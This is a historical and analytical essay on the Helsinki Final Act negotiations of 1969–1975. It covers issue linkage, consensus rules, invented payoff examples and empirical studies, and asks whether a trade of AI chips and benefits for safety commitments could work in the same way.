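# The Helsinki package of 1975 and whether AI chips and benefits could be traded for safety commitments

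## The Helsinki conference and what each side wanted

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a Cold War negotiation among 35 states. It opened in July 1973 and closed on 1 August 1975, when the states' leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Act covered subjects that governments usually handle separately, including frontiers and the use of force, trade and technology, human rights, family visits, and the circulation of foreign newspapers. The Soviet Union had asked for the conference and cared most about frontiers. Western European governments had agreed to it late and cared most about people and information. Both sides accepted provisions they would have preferred to leave out.

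The United States, Canada and every European state except Albania and Andorra signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975). Fifteen of the signatories belonged to NATO, the Western alliance, and seven to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The other thirteen included Yugoslavia, Spain, the Holy See and neutral states such as Sweden and Switzerland. Albania's rulers stayed away because they considered talks with the class enemy heresy, according to Kai Hebel's *The Helsinki Final Act*, a fiftieth-anniversary essay in Engelsberg Ideas.

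Ambassadors held preparatory talks at Dipoli, outside Helsinki, from November 1972 to June 1973. They produced the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), an agenda and rulebook that diplomats called the Blue Book. The conference itself had three stages. In Stage I, at Helsinki from 3 to 7 July 1973, the foreign ministers adopted the Blue Book. According to Hansard (1973), the British foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, told the Commons that the approval was unanimous and that the questions of substance would wait for the next stage. In Stage II, at Geneva from 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975, committees of diplomats drafted the text. For Stage III, the heads of government met in Helsinki from 30 July to 1 August 1975 to sign it.

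At Dipoli the ambassadors had sorted their proposals into groups called baskets, and in Geneva each basket had its own committee. Basket I, on security, held ten principles for relations between states (the Decalogue) and some modest military measures, such as advance notice of large manoeuvres. Basket II covered trade, industrial projects, science, technology, the environment, transport, tourism and migrant labour. Basket III covered information, culture, education and "human contacts", which meant family visits and reunions, marriages between citizens of different states, and travel. A fourth agenda item dealt with what should happen after the conference. Despite the word "security" in its title, the conference hardly dealt with armies. Separate talks in Vienna, on mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR), dealt with reducing the troops in central Europe.

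### Moscow's proposal and the Western refusal

The idea was almost twenty years old when the ministers met. In February 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a draft treaty to his American, British and French counterparts in Berlin. Its terms, in CVCE's *Draft general European Treaty on collective security in Europe* (2013), explain much of the suspicion that followed. Any European state could join, whatever its social system. East and West Germany could join as equals, though Western governments did not then recognise East Germany. Members could not enter alliances whose purposes contradicted the treaty's. The United States would be an observer, alongside communist China.

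Western governments saw this as a plan to remove the Americans from Europe and dissolve NATO. According to a State Department telegram from the Berlin meeting, the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, asked Molotov whether the North Atlantic Treaty was compatible with his draft. In a memorandum of March 1954, which the historian Geoffrey Roberts translated for the Wilson Center's *Molotov's Proposal that the USSR Join NATO, March 1954*, Molotov told his colleagues that critics' main argument was that Moscow wanted to push the United States out and take its place as the dominant power. He proposed to answer it by letting the United States take part and by offering to discuss Soviet membership of NATO. He expected a refusal and thought it would embarrass the West, though Roberts argues that the hope of a propaganda gain did not make the offer insincere. The Western powers rejected the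 offer in May.

The Western powers wanted free elections throughout Germany and reunification before any treaty on European security. There was little prospect of either after West Germany joined NATO and Moscow responded by forming the Warsaw Pact in 1955 (Valls 2005, *The idea of a pan-European security conference*). The Soviet proposal for a security conference lay mostly dormant until the Warsaw Pact revived it in 1965 and repeated it in a declaration at Bucharest in July 1966.

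By then the Soviet motive had become plainer. No general peace treaty had followed the Second World War, so the frontiers produced by the Red Army's advance rested on occupation and partial agreements. In its declarations of the late 1960s, the Warsaw Pact asked for recognition of the two German states and of the Oder-Neisse line, Poland's new border with Germany. It also proposed that it and NATO dissolve at the same time. Valls points out that Western Europeans distrusted this proposal because NATO's integrated defence would vanish while the Soviet Union's separate treaties with each of its allies stayed in force.

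In August 1968 Soviet troops occupied Czechoslovakia to end its reforms, and Moscow afterwards claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. This became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, after the Soviet leader. A conference that endorsed the existing order might now seem to endorse this doctrine too. Keith Hamilton, a historian at the British Foreign Office whose paper appears in *The Helsinki Negotiations* (Kandiah and Staerck 2006), found that senior officials in London suspected Moscow also wanted to obstruct the integration of Western Europe, weaken the Atlantic alliance and lull the public into a false sense of security. But they could not simply refuse a conference, because détente, the relaxation of tension between the blocs, was popular with voters, and France, West Germany and the United States were all improving their own relations with Moscow.

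In June 1970 the Warsaw Pact explicitly agreed that the United States and Canada should attend, removing an old obstacle to the conference. Both blocs' lists of subjects included the renunciation of force and economic co-operation, but only NATO's list, from May 1970, included freer movement for people, ideas and information.

### What the main parties were after

For the Soviet leaders the conference was chiefly about frontiers and each state's freedom to run its own society. In July 1974 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that these could decide war and peace, while a citizen's wish to read a foreign newspaper or visit a sick relative could not. Some months earlier Brezhnev had been blunter, telling the French president, Georges Pompidou, that he favoured wide contacts but would refuse if the West raised them "with the intention to shake our social regime". The *Introduction*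 to Badalassi and Snyder's collection on the CSCE and the end of the Cold War uses both statements to show how far Moscow still saw diplomacy as business between sovereign states. The Soviet leaders also wanted economic gain, though it mattered less to them. In the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*, Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, lists trade, loans, credits and investment among Moscow's rewards from détente, with much more of this coming from Western Europe than from the United States.

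Washington had the least interest in the conference itself. President Nixon's administration faced pressure in Congress to bring troops home, and in September 1972 it accepted the conference in return for a Soviet commitment to exploratory talks on MBFR, according to Hamilton. Henry Kissinger, who ran foreign policy for Nixon and then Gerald Ford, complained of "multilateral diplomacy run amok". Some of the evidence for American indifference comes from British diplomats who had a rival strategy to defend, including Roger Beetham, who wrote that the Americans had greatly overestimated the dangers in the Russian reaction. But Kissinger's remarks support them, as does the administration's tacit acceptance of Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe before the talks began. Officials lower down took Basket III more seriously. A negotiating paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976,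 Volume XXXIX* lists family visits, reunification and exit visas among the key issues, and predicts considerable interest from Congress in the text on families.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had nine members from January 1973, and they did most of the Western bargaining. They had accepted the Soviet idea of a conference on condition that human rights, contacts between people, culture and information went on the agenda. Hamilton describes their aim as changing relations between peoples, whereas Brezhnev spoke of relations between states. They therefore most wanted to avoid a mere declaration of principles, which would give Moscow the acceptance of its frontiers that it wanted but change nothing that a citizen of Prague or Leningrad would notice. The conference also let the nine assert themselves by acting together in foreign policy while the United States was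 absorbed in Vietnam. Beetham recalled that the French cared little for human rights at that stage but liked having a European position different from the American one.

West Germany belonged to the nine and shared these aims, but it also had its own concern in Basket I. Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of reconciliation with the East, the Ostpolitik, had led in 1970 to treaties with Moscow and Warsaw that accepted the existing frontiers in practice. Bonn could accept a promise that nobody would attack those frontiers, but it could not sign anything that made the division of Germany permanent. In a statement that Hakkarainen quotes in *A State of Peace in Europe*, a history of West Germany's part in the CSCE, the West Germans called frontiers "inviolable" but insisted that states must remain free to alter them peacefully and by mutual consent. Much of the bargaining over the Decalogue was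 about that proviso.

| Party | What it wanted | What it feared | Where it lay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | Acceptance of the postwar frontiers and of the political order in Eastern Europe; trade, credits and technology | Contacts and information that would unsettle communist rule | Wants in Baskets I and II, fears in Basket III |
| United States | Talks on troop reductions; steady relations with Moscow | Cuts to its own forces under pressure from Congress; a quarrel with Moscow over human rights | Wants mostly outside the conference; the possible quarrel in Basket III |
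| European Community states | Freer movement of people and information; a common voice in foreign policy | A vague declaration that confirmed Soviet control of the East; a weaker NATO; a deal between the superpowers | Wants in Basket III, fears mostly in Basket I |
| West Germany | Security and better relations with the East, with frontiers still open to change by agreement; the Community's aims in Basket III | A text that made the division of Germany final | Chiefly Basket I |

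The Soviet Union and the Community states wanted things from different baskets, and what each wanted was close to what the other feared. Each cared less about how the other would interpret the result. Five weeks after the signing, Sir Terence Garvey, the British ambassador in Moscow, reported that the Russians would take it as confirmation that NATO would not redraw the map of Europe. According to Fried, they had accepted the human rights language in return for this, and might reasonably have expected it to have as little effect as the promises on Eastern Europe that Stalin had made at Yalta in 1945. American critics interpreted the signing in much the same way that Garvey expected the Russians to.

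### A promise without a treaty, and a veto for everyone

The Final Act is "politically binding". Governments gave their word in public, at the highest level, but they did not conclude a treaty, and no court could hold them to it. The United Nations Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the organisation, and the last clauses of the *Final Act* (1975) declare the text ineligible for registration. Those clauses refer instead to the "high political significance" that the signatories attached to the results. The tenth principle also distinguishes legal from political commitments, since states "conform with" their legal obligations but "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act.

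The text's lack of legal force affected what each side could concede. Western diplomats were determined that the conference should not stand in for the peace conference that had never been held, and a non-binding text let them agree to provisions on frontiers without granting the settlement Moscow had sought since 1954. The Soviet leaders could agree to provisions on family visits and newspapers without taking on a legal duty to open their country. Each side conceded less than the other had asked. A breach would bring complaints and perhaps retaliation in kind, so a great deal depended on whether anyone would keep track of breaches. The signatories did undertake to publish the whole text at home, where their citizens could read what they had promised.

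The other rule that shaped the bargain was that the conference took decisions by consensus, without a vote. The Blue Book defines consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a Representative" and put forward as an obstacle to the decision. The rule made it easier for a state to let an unwelcome clause pass, because it only had to refrain from blocking the clause and could put its own reservation or interpretation on file. The rule also gave every participant a veto over every clause and any change to the rules. Either Liechtenstein, which paid 0.2 per cent of the conference's costs, or the Soviet Union, which paid 8.8 per cent, could stop the text.

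Small states used the consensus rule to press their own demands. According to an American paper in the Ford Library, Romania wanted recognition of the needs of developing countries, while Malta, Cyprus and Yugoslavia wanted attention to states outside the conference, and the drafters had to take these wishes into account to reach agreement. The rule had a larger effect on the main bargain, because no majority could adopt the frontier principles and postpone family visits. British diplomats saw from the start that they might have to slow down the committee on principles, whose work Moscow wanted finished, until the committee on Basket III had produced results.

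### Two senses of linkage

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. At Helsinki the word covers two distinct practices. One is the package within a single negotiation, in which the parties put different subjects into one document that each must accept or reject as a whole. The Final Act's three baskets were such a package.

The other is pressure across a whole relationship, in which a government withholds something in one field until its rival moves in another. The two matters need not appear in the same text. Nixon's exchange of the conference for troop talks was of this kind, as was Bonn's approach in 1969 and 1970. Hakkarainen heads his chapter on those years with an assessment that Brandt hoped to use the Soviet interest in a conference as leverage, and he describes how Western allies supported tying the conference to Bonn's dealings over Germany.

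A package records the concessions together, so a government that disowns one part gives the others a reason to disown theirs. Pressure across a relationship lasts only while one side keeps withholding something, which also hurts that side. The pressure can also be used up, since the West could not bargain with its attendance again once it had agreed to attend a conference. Western governments used this pressure to decide whether and when the conference would open, then relied on the package to settle what the conference would cover.

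In 1975 the Soviet Union accepted terms on human contacts that its leaders had always called a domestic affair, and Western governments accepted a declaration on frontiers at a conference they had first refused in 1954. A similar trade in artificial intelligence would mainly be between the United States and China. It would exchange compute access (the ability to buy advanced AI chips or use them remotely through data centres) and a share in the benefits of advanced AI for safety commitments, which are promises by a state to limit, test, secure or report on dangerous AI development or use. What makes rivals accept terms they dislike, and could the method that worked on frontiers and family visits work for AI?

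## When tying issues together makes a deal possible

A government will accept terms it dislikes if other terms in the same deal are worth more to it. Economists and political scientists developed this idea, which they called issue linkage, in the decade or so after the Final Act. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most of the well-publicised proposals for linkage came from governments trying to use their strength, or their veto, in one field to gain influence in another. Borrowing from the theory of exchange, they argued that two governments can also link issues because both gain, as two traders do when they swap goods they value differently. This kind of linkage allows governments to complete agreements that would fail if they negotiated each subject alone.

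### A package in numbers

In an invented example, Western recognition of the postwar borders is worth +8 to the East and -3 to the West, while an Eastern promise to allow human contacts is worth -4 to the East and +6 to the West. If the two issues were negotiated separately, the West would refuse recognition and the East would refuse contacts. If both go into one document, the East gets 8 - 4 = +4 and the West gets 6 - 3 = +3, so both sign.

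The East's and the West's points need not be on the same scale, because each government only has to find that its own gains outweigh its own losses. This happens when the two sides care most about different things, which McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls "offsetting distributional patterns". If the West had minded recognition as much as it wanted the contacts, at -6 instead of -3, its gains and losses would have cancelled out and it would have had no reason to sign.

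Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, name transfers and issue linkage as probably the two most popular proposals for getting countries to co-operate. The East could have offered money for recognition of its frontiers, but few governments could defend taking cash for that at home, and a concession on another issue is easier to explain.

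These payoffs make a deal possible but don't determine its terms. A text that promised only three quarters of the contacts would be worth (+5, +1.5), and both sides would still prefer it to no deal. Negotiation theorists call the range of such terms the zone of possible agreement, and most haggling is over where in that zone the text will fall.

Each side must also be able to withhold what the other wants. Suppose earlier treaties have already delivered most of the recognition, as West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw did in part, and the remainder is worth only (+2, -1). Adding the contacts at (-4, +6) brings the package to (-2, +5). The West prefers this package to the original one, but the East now refuses because it already has most of the recognition it would get in return for the contacts.

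The West can make the deal acceptable to the East by adding something else the East wants. If trade and technology are worth +3 to the East and -1 to the West, the total becomes +1 for the East and +4 for the West, and the East signs.

| Terms on the table (invented figures) | East | West | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition of borders alone | +8 | -3 | West refuses |
| Human contacts alone | -4 | +6 | East refuses |
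| Recognition and contacts | +4 | +3 | Both sign |
| Remaining recognition and contacts, after earlier treaties | -2 | +5 | East refuses |
| Remaining recognition, contacts, trade and technology | +1 | +4 | Both sign |

The repair has a drawback that the last row doesn't show. The earlier treaties gave the East +6 and the West -2. Together with the final package, they give the East +7 and the West +2. If the West had held back recognition and traded it once, the East would have got +4 and the West +3. Making its concessions in two stages therefore leaves the West one point worse off and the East three points better off. Whether the West made a mistake depends on what it received for the treaties when it signed them, which the example leaves out.

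Negotiators sometimes draw up tables like this one. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, cites their use in talks on the Panama Canal and on American bases in the Philippines. He also notes that a delegation head who prefers one package to another is making the same calculation by judgement. The method's weakness is that it gives each state a single score, even though the ministry that gains from trade is seldom the one that has to issue the exit visas.

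### Exchange, threats and changing ideas

*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines linkage more broadly than the exchange Tollison and Willett describe, to include pressure across a whole relationship. Stein models linkage between pairs of governments with two options each, and distinguishes coerced, threat-induced and mutual linkage. Linkage is mutual when two governments, each pursuing its own best policy, arrive at a result that both like less than another available result. They can reach the better result by making their choices depend on each other's.

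In threat-induced linkage, which resembles blackmail, one government gets its way by threatening to do something harmful if the other does not comply. Stein notes that some threatened acts, such as killing hostages, cannot be undone, and that whether an act can be undone affects whether anyone believes the threat.

It can be hard to tell an offer from a threat, because the difference depends on what each side regards as normal. If East and West have little trade and the West offers more in return for family visits, the East can decline and be no worse off than before. If trade is already flowing and the West threatens to stop it, the East loses by declining. The Nixon administration put similar pressure on an ally when it tied limits on Japanese textile exports to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces still occupied. Tokyo accepted a textile deal it disliked.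 Yet the same administration refused to link security and trade to get similar limits from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although their exports threatened the same American industry. Governments do not always want to use linkage even when it works, especially against a partner whose goodwill they need for other things.

In *Why Collaborate?*, the political scientist Ernst Haas (1980) argues that governments redefine issues, and link them in new ways, as their knowledge and objectives change. He contrasts tactical linkage, in which a negotiator adds an unrelated subject to extract a concession, with substantive linkage, which rests on a shared understanding that the subjects belong together. The Helsinki package contained some of both. The Soviet leaders saw no inherent connection between frontiers and newspapers, and treated the provisions on newspapers as a concession. The Community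 governments did connect the two, because they aimed to change relations between peoples, but the Soviet leaders never accepted this connection, so the understanding was not shared.

Haas was sceptical of packages that weak states assemble for bargaining strength. His example was the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, which dealt with navigation, fishing, seabed mining and much else between 1973 and 1982. He called this packaging "premature" because the subjects were united only by the fact that the resources lay on or under the water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls his view "really wrong". The objection has some force, because a coastal state may claim fish and oil two hundred miles out, in waters that foreign navies and tankers want to cross, so a rule on one subject changes the value of a rule on the other.

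### Signing and performing

The parts of a package also have to depend on each other, and this is harder to arrange after the signing than before it. A government can recognise a frontier quickly, but family visits continue for years and each one needs an exit visa that officials can refuse.

Suppose, in the last version of the example, that the East carries out only a share p of the promised contacts. The West loses 1 on the remaining recognition and 1 on the trade and technology, and gains 6p from the contacts, so its result is 6p - 2. This is positive only if p is above one third, so the West should sign only if it expects the East to carry out more than a third of the contacts. The East's result is 2 + 3 - 4p, or 5 - 4p, which rises from +1 if it carries out all of them to +5 if it carries out none.

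The threshold depends on how much the West gives up. In the original package, where the West lost 3 from recognition and trade was not included, it needed a share above one half. The less the West gives up, the poorer the performance it can accept. The threshold applies to the share the West expects, and the actual share can be very different. If the West thinks full performance and complete default are equally likely, it expects a share of one half and a result of +1, but it will actually get either +4 or -2. Moscow's performance after 1975 was uneven, and few Western officials had counted on much.

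The West has some leverage over the East if its own part of the deal also continues after the signing. It cannot easily take back recognition, but it can stop trade. If the East allows a share p of the contacts, it gets 5 - 4p while trade continues, compared with 2 from recognition alone if trade stops. So in this example the East would allow up to three quarters of the contacts to keep the trade, but would rather lose the trade than allow all of them. The West must also be willing to carry out the threat. Stopping trade saves it one point, but it may lose whatever visits the East still allows. Once the East allows more than a sixth of them, the West does better in the short run by tolerating the shortfall.

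Only the prospect of future dealings gives the West a reason to be stricter than that. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, studied two parties who repeatedly play several prisoner's dilemmas at once. In each game, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown that co-operation can survive in a single repeated game of this kind if the players expect to keep meeting, because each can punish cheating in later rounds. McGinnis proved that players who link several games can sometimes co-operate in a game where co-operation would not be rational if that game were played alone.

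In a second invented example, a government gains 5 by cheating on family visits now and loses 3 later, when the other side retaliates on visits, so it cheats. On trade it gains 2 by cheating and loses 6 later, so it keeps its word. If the other side announces that cheating on either will end co-operation on both, cheating on both gains 7 and loses 9. The government then keeps both promises, because the surplus of 4 on trade more than covers the shortfall of 2 on visits.

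The preprint *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* calls this reallocating "slack enforcement power". The argument holds when the issues are separable, meaning that success on one does not change the value of the other. Linkage works better still when the issues are substitutes, because a government that has lost one benefit needs the other more, so losing both hurts more than the two separate losses combined. When the issues are complements, each is worth less without the other, so losing both hurts less than the separate losses combined. In that case, the preprint suggests keeping the issues apart and delegating them to different independent national agencies.

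### What linkage can destroy

Pooling punishments can also spread the failure on visits to a trade agreement that works on its own. If cheating on trade in the example costs 3 later instead of 6, the trade agreement still survives alone, since 3 is more than the 2 gained by cheating. But once the issues are linked, cheating on both gains 7 and costs 6, so the government cheats on both. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) describes a similar danger between levels of politics, where a breakdown in a government's dealings at home can trigger one abroad, and vice versa. It also sets out conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and international issues separate.

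Sebenius found that adding issues to a negotiation can create a zone of possible agreement, hand one side a gain at the other's expense, or shrink the zone until nothing is left. A simple example shows the last two effects. Suppose that East and West could agree, without any package, to notify each other of dangerous accidents, and that this is worth (+2, +2). The East could refuse to sign unless the West also grants the remaining recognition, at (+2, -1). The West must then choose between (+4, +1) and nothing, and if it gives in, it gets half of what the accident agreement alone would have given it. If the East instead demands the full recognition of the original example, at (+8, -3), the total is (+10, -1), so the West refuses and the accident agreement is lost too. This kind of hostage-taking works best on the agreements that both sides most want.

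Under a consensus rule like the CSCE's, a larger agenda also gives more governments a reason to use their veto. The final package in the table leaves the East a margin of 1. If a small state insists on a clause that lowers the East's payoff by 2, the deal will fail, even if that state wanted it to succeed. If the clause lowers the payoff by only half a point, the East will probably accept it. A holdout can therefore bargain for the surplus that the linkage created.

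Adding parties can sometimes help a negotiation. Sebenius gives the example of a business owner who cannot agree on a price with a buyer who is more afraid of risk than he is. The buyer brings in partners to share the risk, so each needs less of a discount and they can all agree on a price. But he warns that complexity, unforeseen links between issues and the cost of negotiating can upset such calculations.

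The law of the sea conference shows how one dispute can hold up a whole package. States had to accept its convention, adopted in 1982, as a whole. The Reagan administration accepted most of the text but refused to sign because it objected to the rules on deep-sea mining. The convention came into force only in 1994, after governments had negotiated a further agreement that changed those rules. In the package's defence, the text survived and most states eventually joined, but a dispute over minerals that nobody was yet mining commercially had delayed rules on straits and fisheries for twelve years.

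*Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries that trade with one another and pollute one another's territory. They can make separate agreements on trade and pollution with different partners unless a rule requires every agreement to cover both. That rule makes worldwide co-operation more viable in some cases, has no effect in others, and sometimes does harm. In a 1964 essay that Sebenius cites, the lawyer Roger Fisher argued for splitting conflicts into small pieces. His advice is consistent with the theory of linkage, since it suits any subject that both sides would settle on its own merits.

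### Tests on alliances and farm trade

For a long time, the evidence that linkage helps came largely from case studies. Collections of signed treaties could not settle whether it does, because they leave out the talks that failed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, combined records of failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 with a database of concluded alliance treaties. He tested whether offering to add economic terms to a military alliance made agreement more likely. He used matching, which compares negotiations that included such an offer with others that were similar in measured respects but did not.

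In his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast estimates that the offers raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points, which would turn an even chance into about 86 per cent. But between 1815, when the data begin, and 1860, offers of trade co-operation had no positive effect. One possible reason is that commercial treaties became common in Europe only after Britain and France signed theirs in 1860. Matching also cannot correct for unrecorded differences between negotiations. A government that badly wanted an alliance may have been more likely both to offer trade terms and to compromise on everything else, in which case some of the offer's apparent effect was due to the government's eagerness.

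The result is hard to apply to Helsinki mainly because it comes from alliance negotiations, where the parties want to join forces. They disagree about how much each will contribute, and trade terms can make up the difference. The Soviet Union and the Western governments were adversaries, and each suspected that the other would use any gains against it. A positive result for prospective allies makes it more plausible that linkage can work between rivals, but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

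Poast also tested whether linked promises last. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. He regarded them as a hard case because they are so likely to be invaded that others hesitate to defend them. Compared with buffer states in other alliances, those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations, fewer attacks by third parties and fewer opportunistic breaches by their own allies. In terms of the worked example, this is evidence that a link can raise p. The dissertation concludes that linkage should therefore be useful in nearly any context, which goes too far. An ally that writes trade terms into a treaty may already have had more at stake in the buffer state's survival, and would have been more likely to defend it anyway.

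Another test comes from farm trade, where farmers' resistance makes it very hard for governments to lower barriers. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union. She argues that linkage weakens this resistance by giving other domestic groups a stake in the outcome. For example, if a farm concession is tied to access for industrial exports, manufacturers have a reason to lobby against the farmers. Her statistics support this where an international institution keeps the issues linked, since a link that negotiators can drop at any moment is not a credible threat. These were again talks between friendly governments, and the lobbies she describes had no counterpart in the Soviet Union. But the point about institutions applies to rivals at least as much. The governments that began discussing a European security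 conference in 1969 had no standing body to keep their issues linked, and had to decide for themselves which issues would depend on which.

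## Setting entry conditions and the agenda, 1969 to 1973

On 17 March 1969, seven months after its troops entered Czechoslovakia, the Warsaw Pact appealed from Budapest for a European security conference. In May the Finnish government offered Helsinki as the venue and asked other governments for their views. Because Moscow wanted a conference and the West did not need one, Western governments began to discuss what they should obtain before agreeing to attend. According to Bürgisser and Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (2026), an edition of diplomatic documents from fifteen countries, most of the Western and neutral governments that the Finns consulted insisted on American participation, and many saw the unsettled German question as an obstacle.

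### The price of attending

Seats for the United States and Canada were the easiest condition for Moscow to accept. The Canadian government pointed out that Europe's quarrels had repeatedly drawn Canada into war, and tied its own seat to the American one to avoid "second class status". In April 1969 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that Moscow did not intend to dictate who took part, and the Warsaw Pact publicly accepted American and Canadian participation in June 1970.

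Berlin was a harder problem because West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the Soviet Union and East Germany could interrupt the roads and railways that supplied it. A conference would also seat East Germany as an equal. Hakkarainen reports that the French in particular feared this would worsen West Berlin's position unless the four occupying powers (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union) settled it beforehand. The four powers began talks on 26 March 1970. At Rome in May, NATO's foreign ministers said they would enter multilateral contacts if there was progress in the current talks, particularly on Germany and Berlin. At Brussels in December, they raised the condition to a "satisfactory conclusion" to the Berlin talks.

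The four powers reached agreement on 3 September 1971. The Soviet Union promised unimpeded civilian traffic to West Berlin, and the Western powers confirmed that the city's western sectors were not a constituent part of West Germany.

Bonn's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw were a less direct part of the entry conditions, because the Soviet Union wanted West Germany to ratify them. Brandt's government signed them in 1970 but would not ratify until the four powers had settled Berlin. Moscow then refused to complete the Berlin agreement until West Germany ratified. The Bundestag, the West German parliament, approved both treaties on 17 May 1972. On 3 June the treaties came into force and the four powers signed the protocol that put the Berlin agreement into effect, so neither side had to act first. Bürgisser and Zala note that Bonn had also made that protocol its condition for starting preparatory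 talks, so the signatures removed the last large obstacle to the conference.

The Americans' own demand was for talks on reducing troops in central Europe. In the spring of 1972 they agreed that these talks would run alongside the conference and be largely separate from it. According to the State Department, the two superpowers planned to open the conference on 30 June 1973, expected it to close that September, and planned to start the troop negotiations a month later. The conference closed almost two years later than expected, and the troop negotiations began in Vienna while it was still sitting. They ended in 1989 without an agreement. The Americans had asked only for a negotiation and obtained only that, but it did let the administration tell Congress that bringing troops home unilaterally would throw away a bargaining position.

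| Western demand | What the West obtained | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American and Canadian seats | Full participation | Conceded in June 1970, written into the Blue Book in June 1973 |
| A Berlin settlement | A Soviet undertaking on access to West Berlin | Agreed on 3 September 1971, in force on 3 June 1972 |
| Treaties between Bonn and its eastern neighbours | Promises not to use force, on terms that Bonn held to be compatible with German unity | Signed on 12 August (Moscow) and 7 December 1970 (Warsaw), in force on 3 June 1972 |
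| Progress between the two German states | A treaty, after NATO had dropped the explicit condition | Condition dropped in December 1970, treaty signed on 21 December 1972 |
| Talks on force reductions | Talks, but no reductions | Exploratory from 31 January 1973, full negotiations from 30 October 1973 |

### Bahr's lever

Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser on foreign policy, had the clearest idea of how to use the conference. Before he took over the talks with Gromyko in January 1970, he told Brandt that the conference could not happen without West Germany, which gave Bonn leverage to get a treaty renouncing force. He added that this leverage would weaken as the conference approached. Hans Ruete, a senior official at the foreign ministry, had already told a British diplomat that Bonn needed to use this "bait" fairly soon.

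Gromyko told Bahr that he wanted no horse-trading. Bahr replied that he didn't either, but said that if the talks succeeded, Bonn would have a strong argument for persuading the more sceptical Western powers to attend the conference, and if they failed, those powers would think Bonn mad to rush into one. Gromyko had resented this link between the talks and the conference when it sounded like a threat, but he welcomed it as an offer of help. In March he put a clause on the conference into his own draft. Bahr removed the phrase "all-European", which might have excluded the North Americans, and on 11 March the two delegations agreed that their countries would do "everything in their power" to bring the conference about. The clause went into the Bahr Paper, which prepared the Moscow Treaty.

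Hakkarainen thinks it plausible that this promise eased the way to the treaty, though the archives do not prove it. It may have helped in East Berlin too. Also on 11 March, a Soviet intervention cleared the way for the first meeting between the heads of the two German governments, at Erfurt eight days later. According to American intelligence reports, however, Bahr and Brandt had said in private that the Soviet side kept suggesting the link. If so, Bonn was pressing for a link that Moscow already favoured.

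Once Bonn had promised to support the conference, it could no longer offer that support in exchange for other concessions. The Soviet ambassador soon urged the West Germans to promote the conference at NATO's next meeting, and officials in East Berlin noted that they could quote the promise against any further preconditions. Helmut Allardt, the West German ambassador in Moscow, later complained that Bahr had given away a trump card for too little. Hakkarainen is probably right to reject most of this complaint, since a treaty with Moscow was worth much more than a promise to attend a conference. But he accepts that the promise made support for the conference much less useful as leverage elsewhere.

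Bonn's foreign ministry then tried to get the whole alliance to make progress between the two German states a condition for the conference. It never managed to say how much progress would be enough, as it admitted in internal papers. It also depended on its allies, especially Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister. In December 1969 he had urged Bonn to take the lead in setting conditions. By December 1970, after Pompidou had visited Moscow and come out in favour of the conference, Schumann would accept only Berlin as a condition. The Americans and the British supported Bonn, but the French would not change their position, and within weeks the West Germans had given up the demand.

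By then the West Germans were taking more interest in what the conference would discuss. In 1969 their foreign ministry had described the conference as one part of a long process with no quick gains. It had focused first on troop reductions, which Hakkarainen thinks partly blinded it to other possibilities. By the spring of 1972 the ministry had a full strategy. Bonn had started asking its allies to protect the possibility of changing frontiers peacefully, and the ministry called contacts between people and the exchange of information the most important visible benchmark of détente. It hoped that a text on these subjects would also help it deal with East Germany. Bonn still wanted easier contact between Germans, but it now sought this through the conference's results instead of demanding it as a condition for attending.

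### Washington's wider trade

Nixon and Kissinger wanted to link far more, with progress on all the major issues together. *The New Balance in Asia*, a chapter on their diplomacy, describes their objection to a "selective détente" in which Moscow could be difficult on some questions and still enjoy the benefits of others. Romano (2009), in *Détente, entente, or linkage?*, argues that the conference was a case of this policy. She finds that the White House cared about NATO's cohesion but decided what to do about the conference mainly on the basis of its relationship with the Kremlin.

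Kissinger's visit to Moscow in September 1972, when he exchanged American acceptance of the conference for exploratory troop talks, fits this account. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* for 8 September, just before the trip, shows that one conversation covered a trade agreement, wartime debts, export credits, the announcement of "two conferences" and a date for the next arms-control talks. The log of a conversation a week later lists much the same subjects. A list of subjects cannot prove that one was traded for another, but it suggests that the conference was a small part of US-Soviet dealings.

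The drawback of the exchange became clear in December. The Soviets claimed that Washington had promised to open the conference in June 1973 and to restrict the preparatory talks to procedure. In memoranda published in *Opening Negotiations, December 1972–July 1973*, a chapter of the State Department's published documents, Kissinger's adviser on Soviet affairs, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, rejected the second claim but felt bound by the date. The official American reply had called June a "reasonable target" if the preparations justified it. Sonnenfeldt warned that dropping this condition would cause a major problem with the allies, who were using the date to get a detailed agenda.

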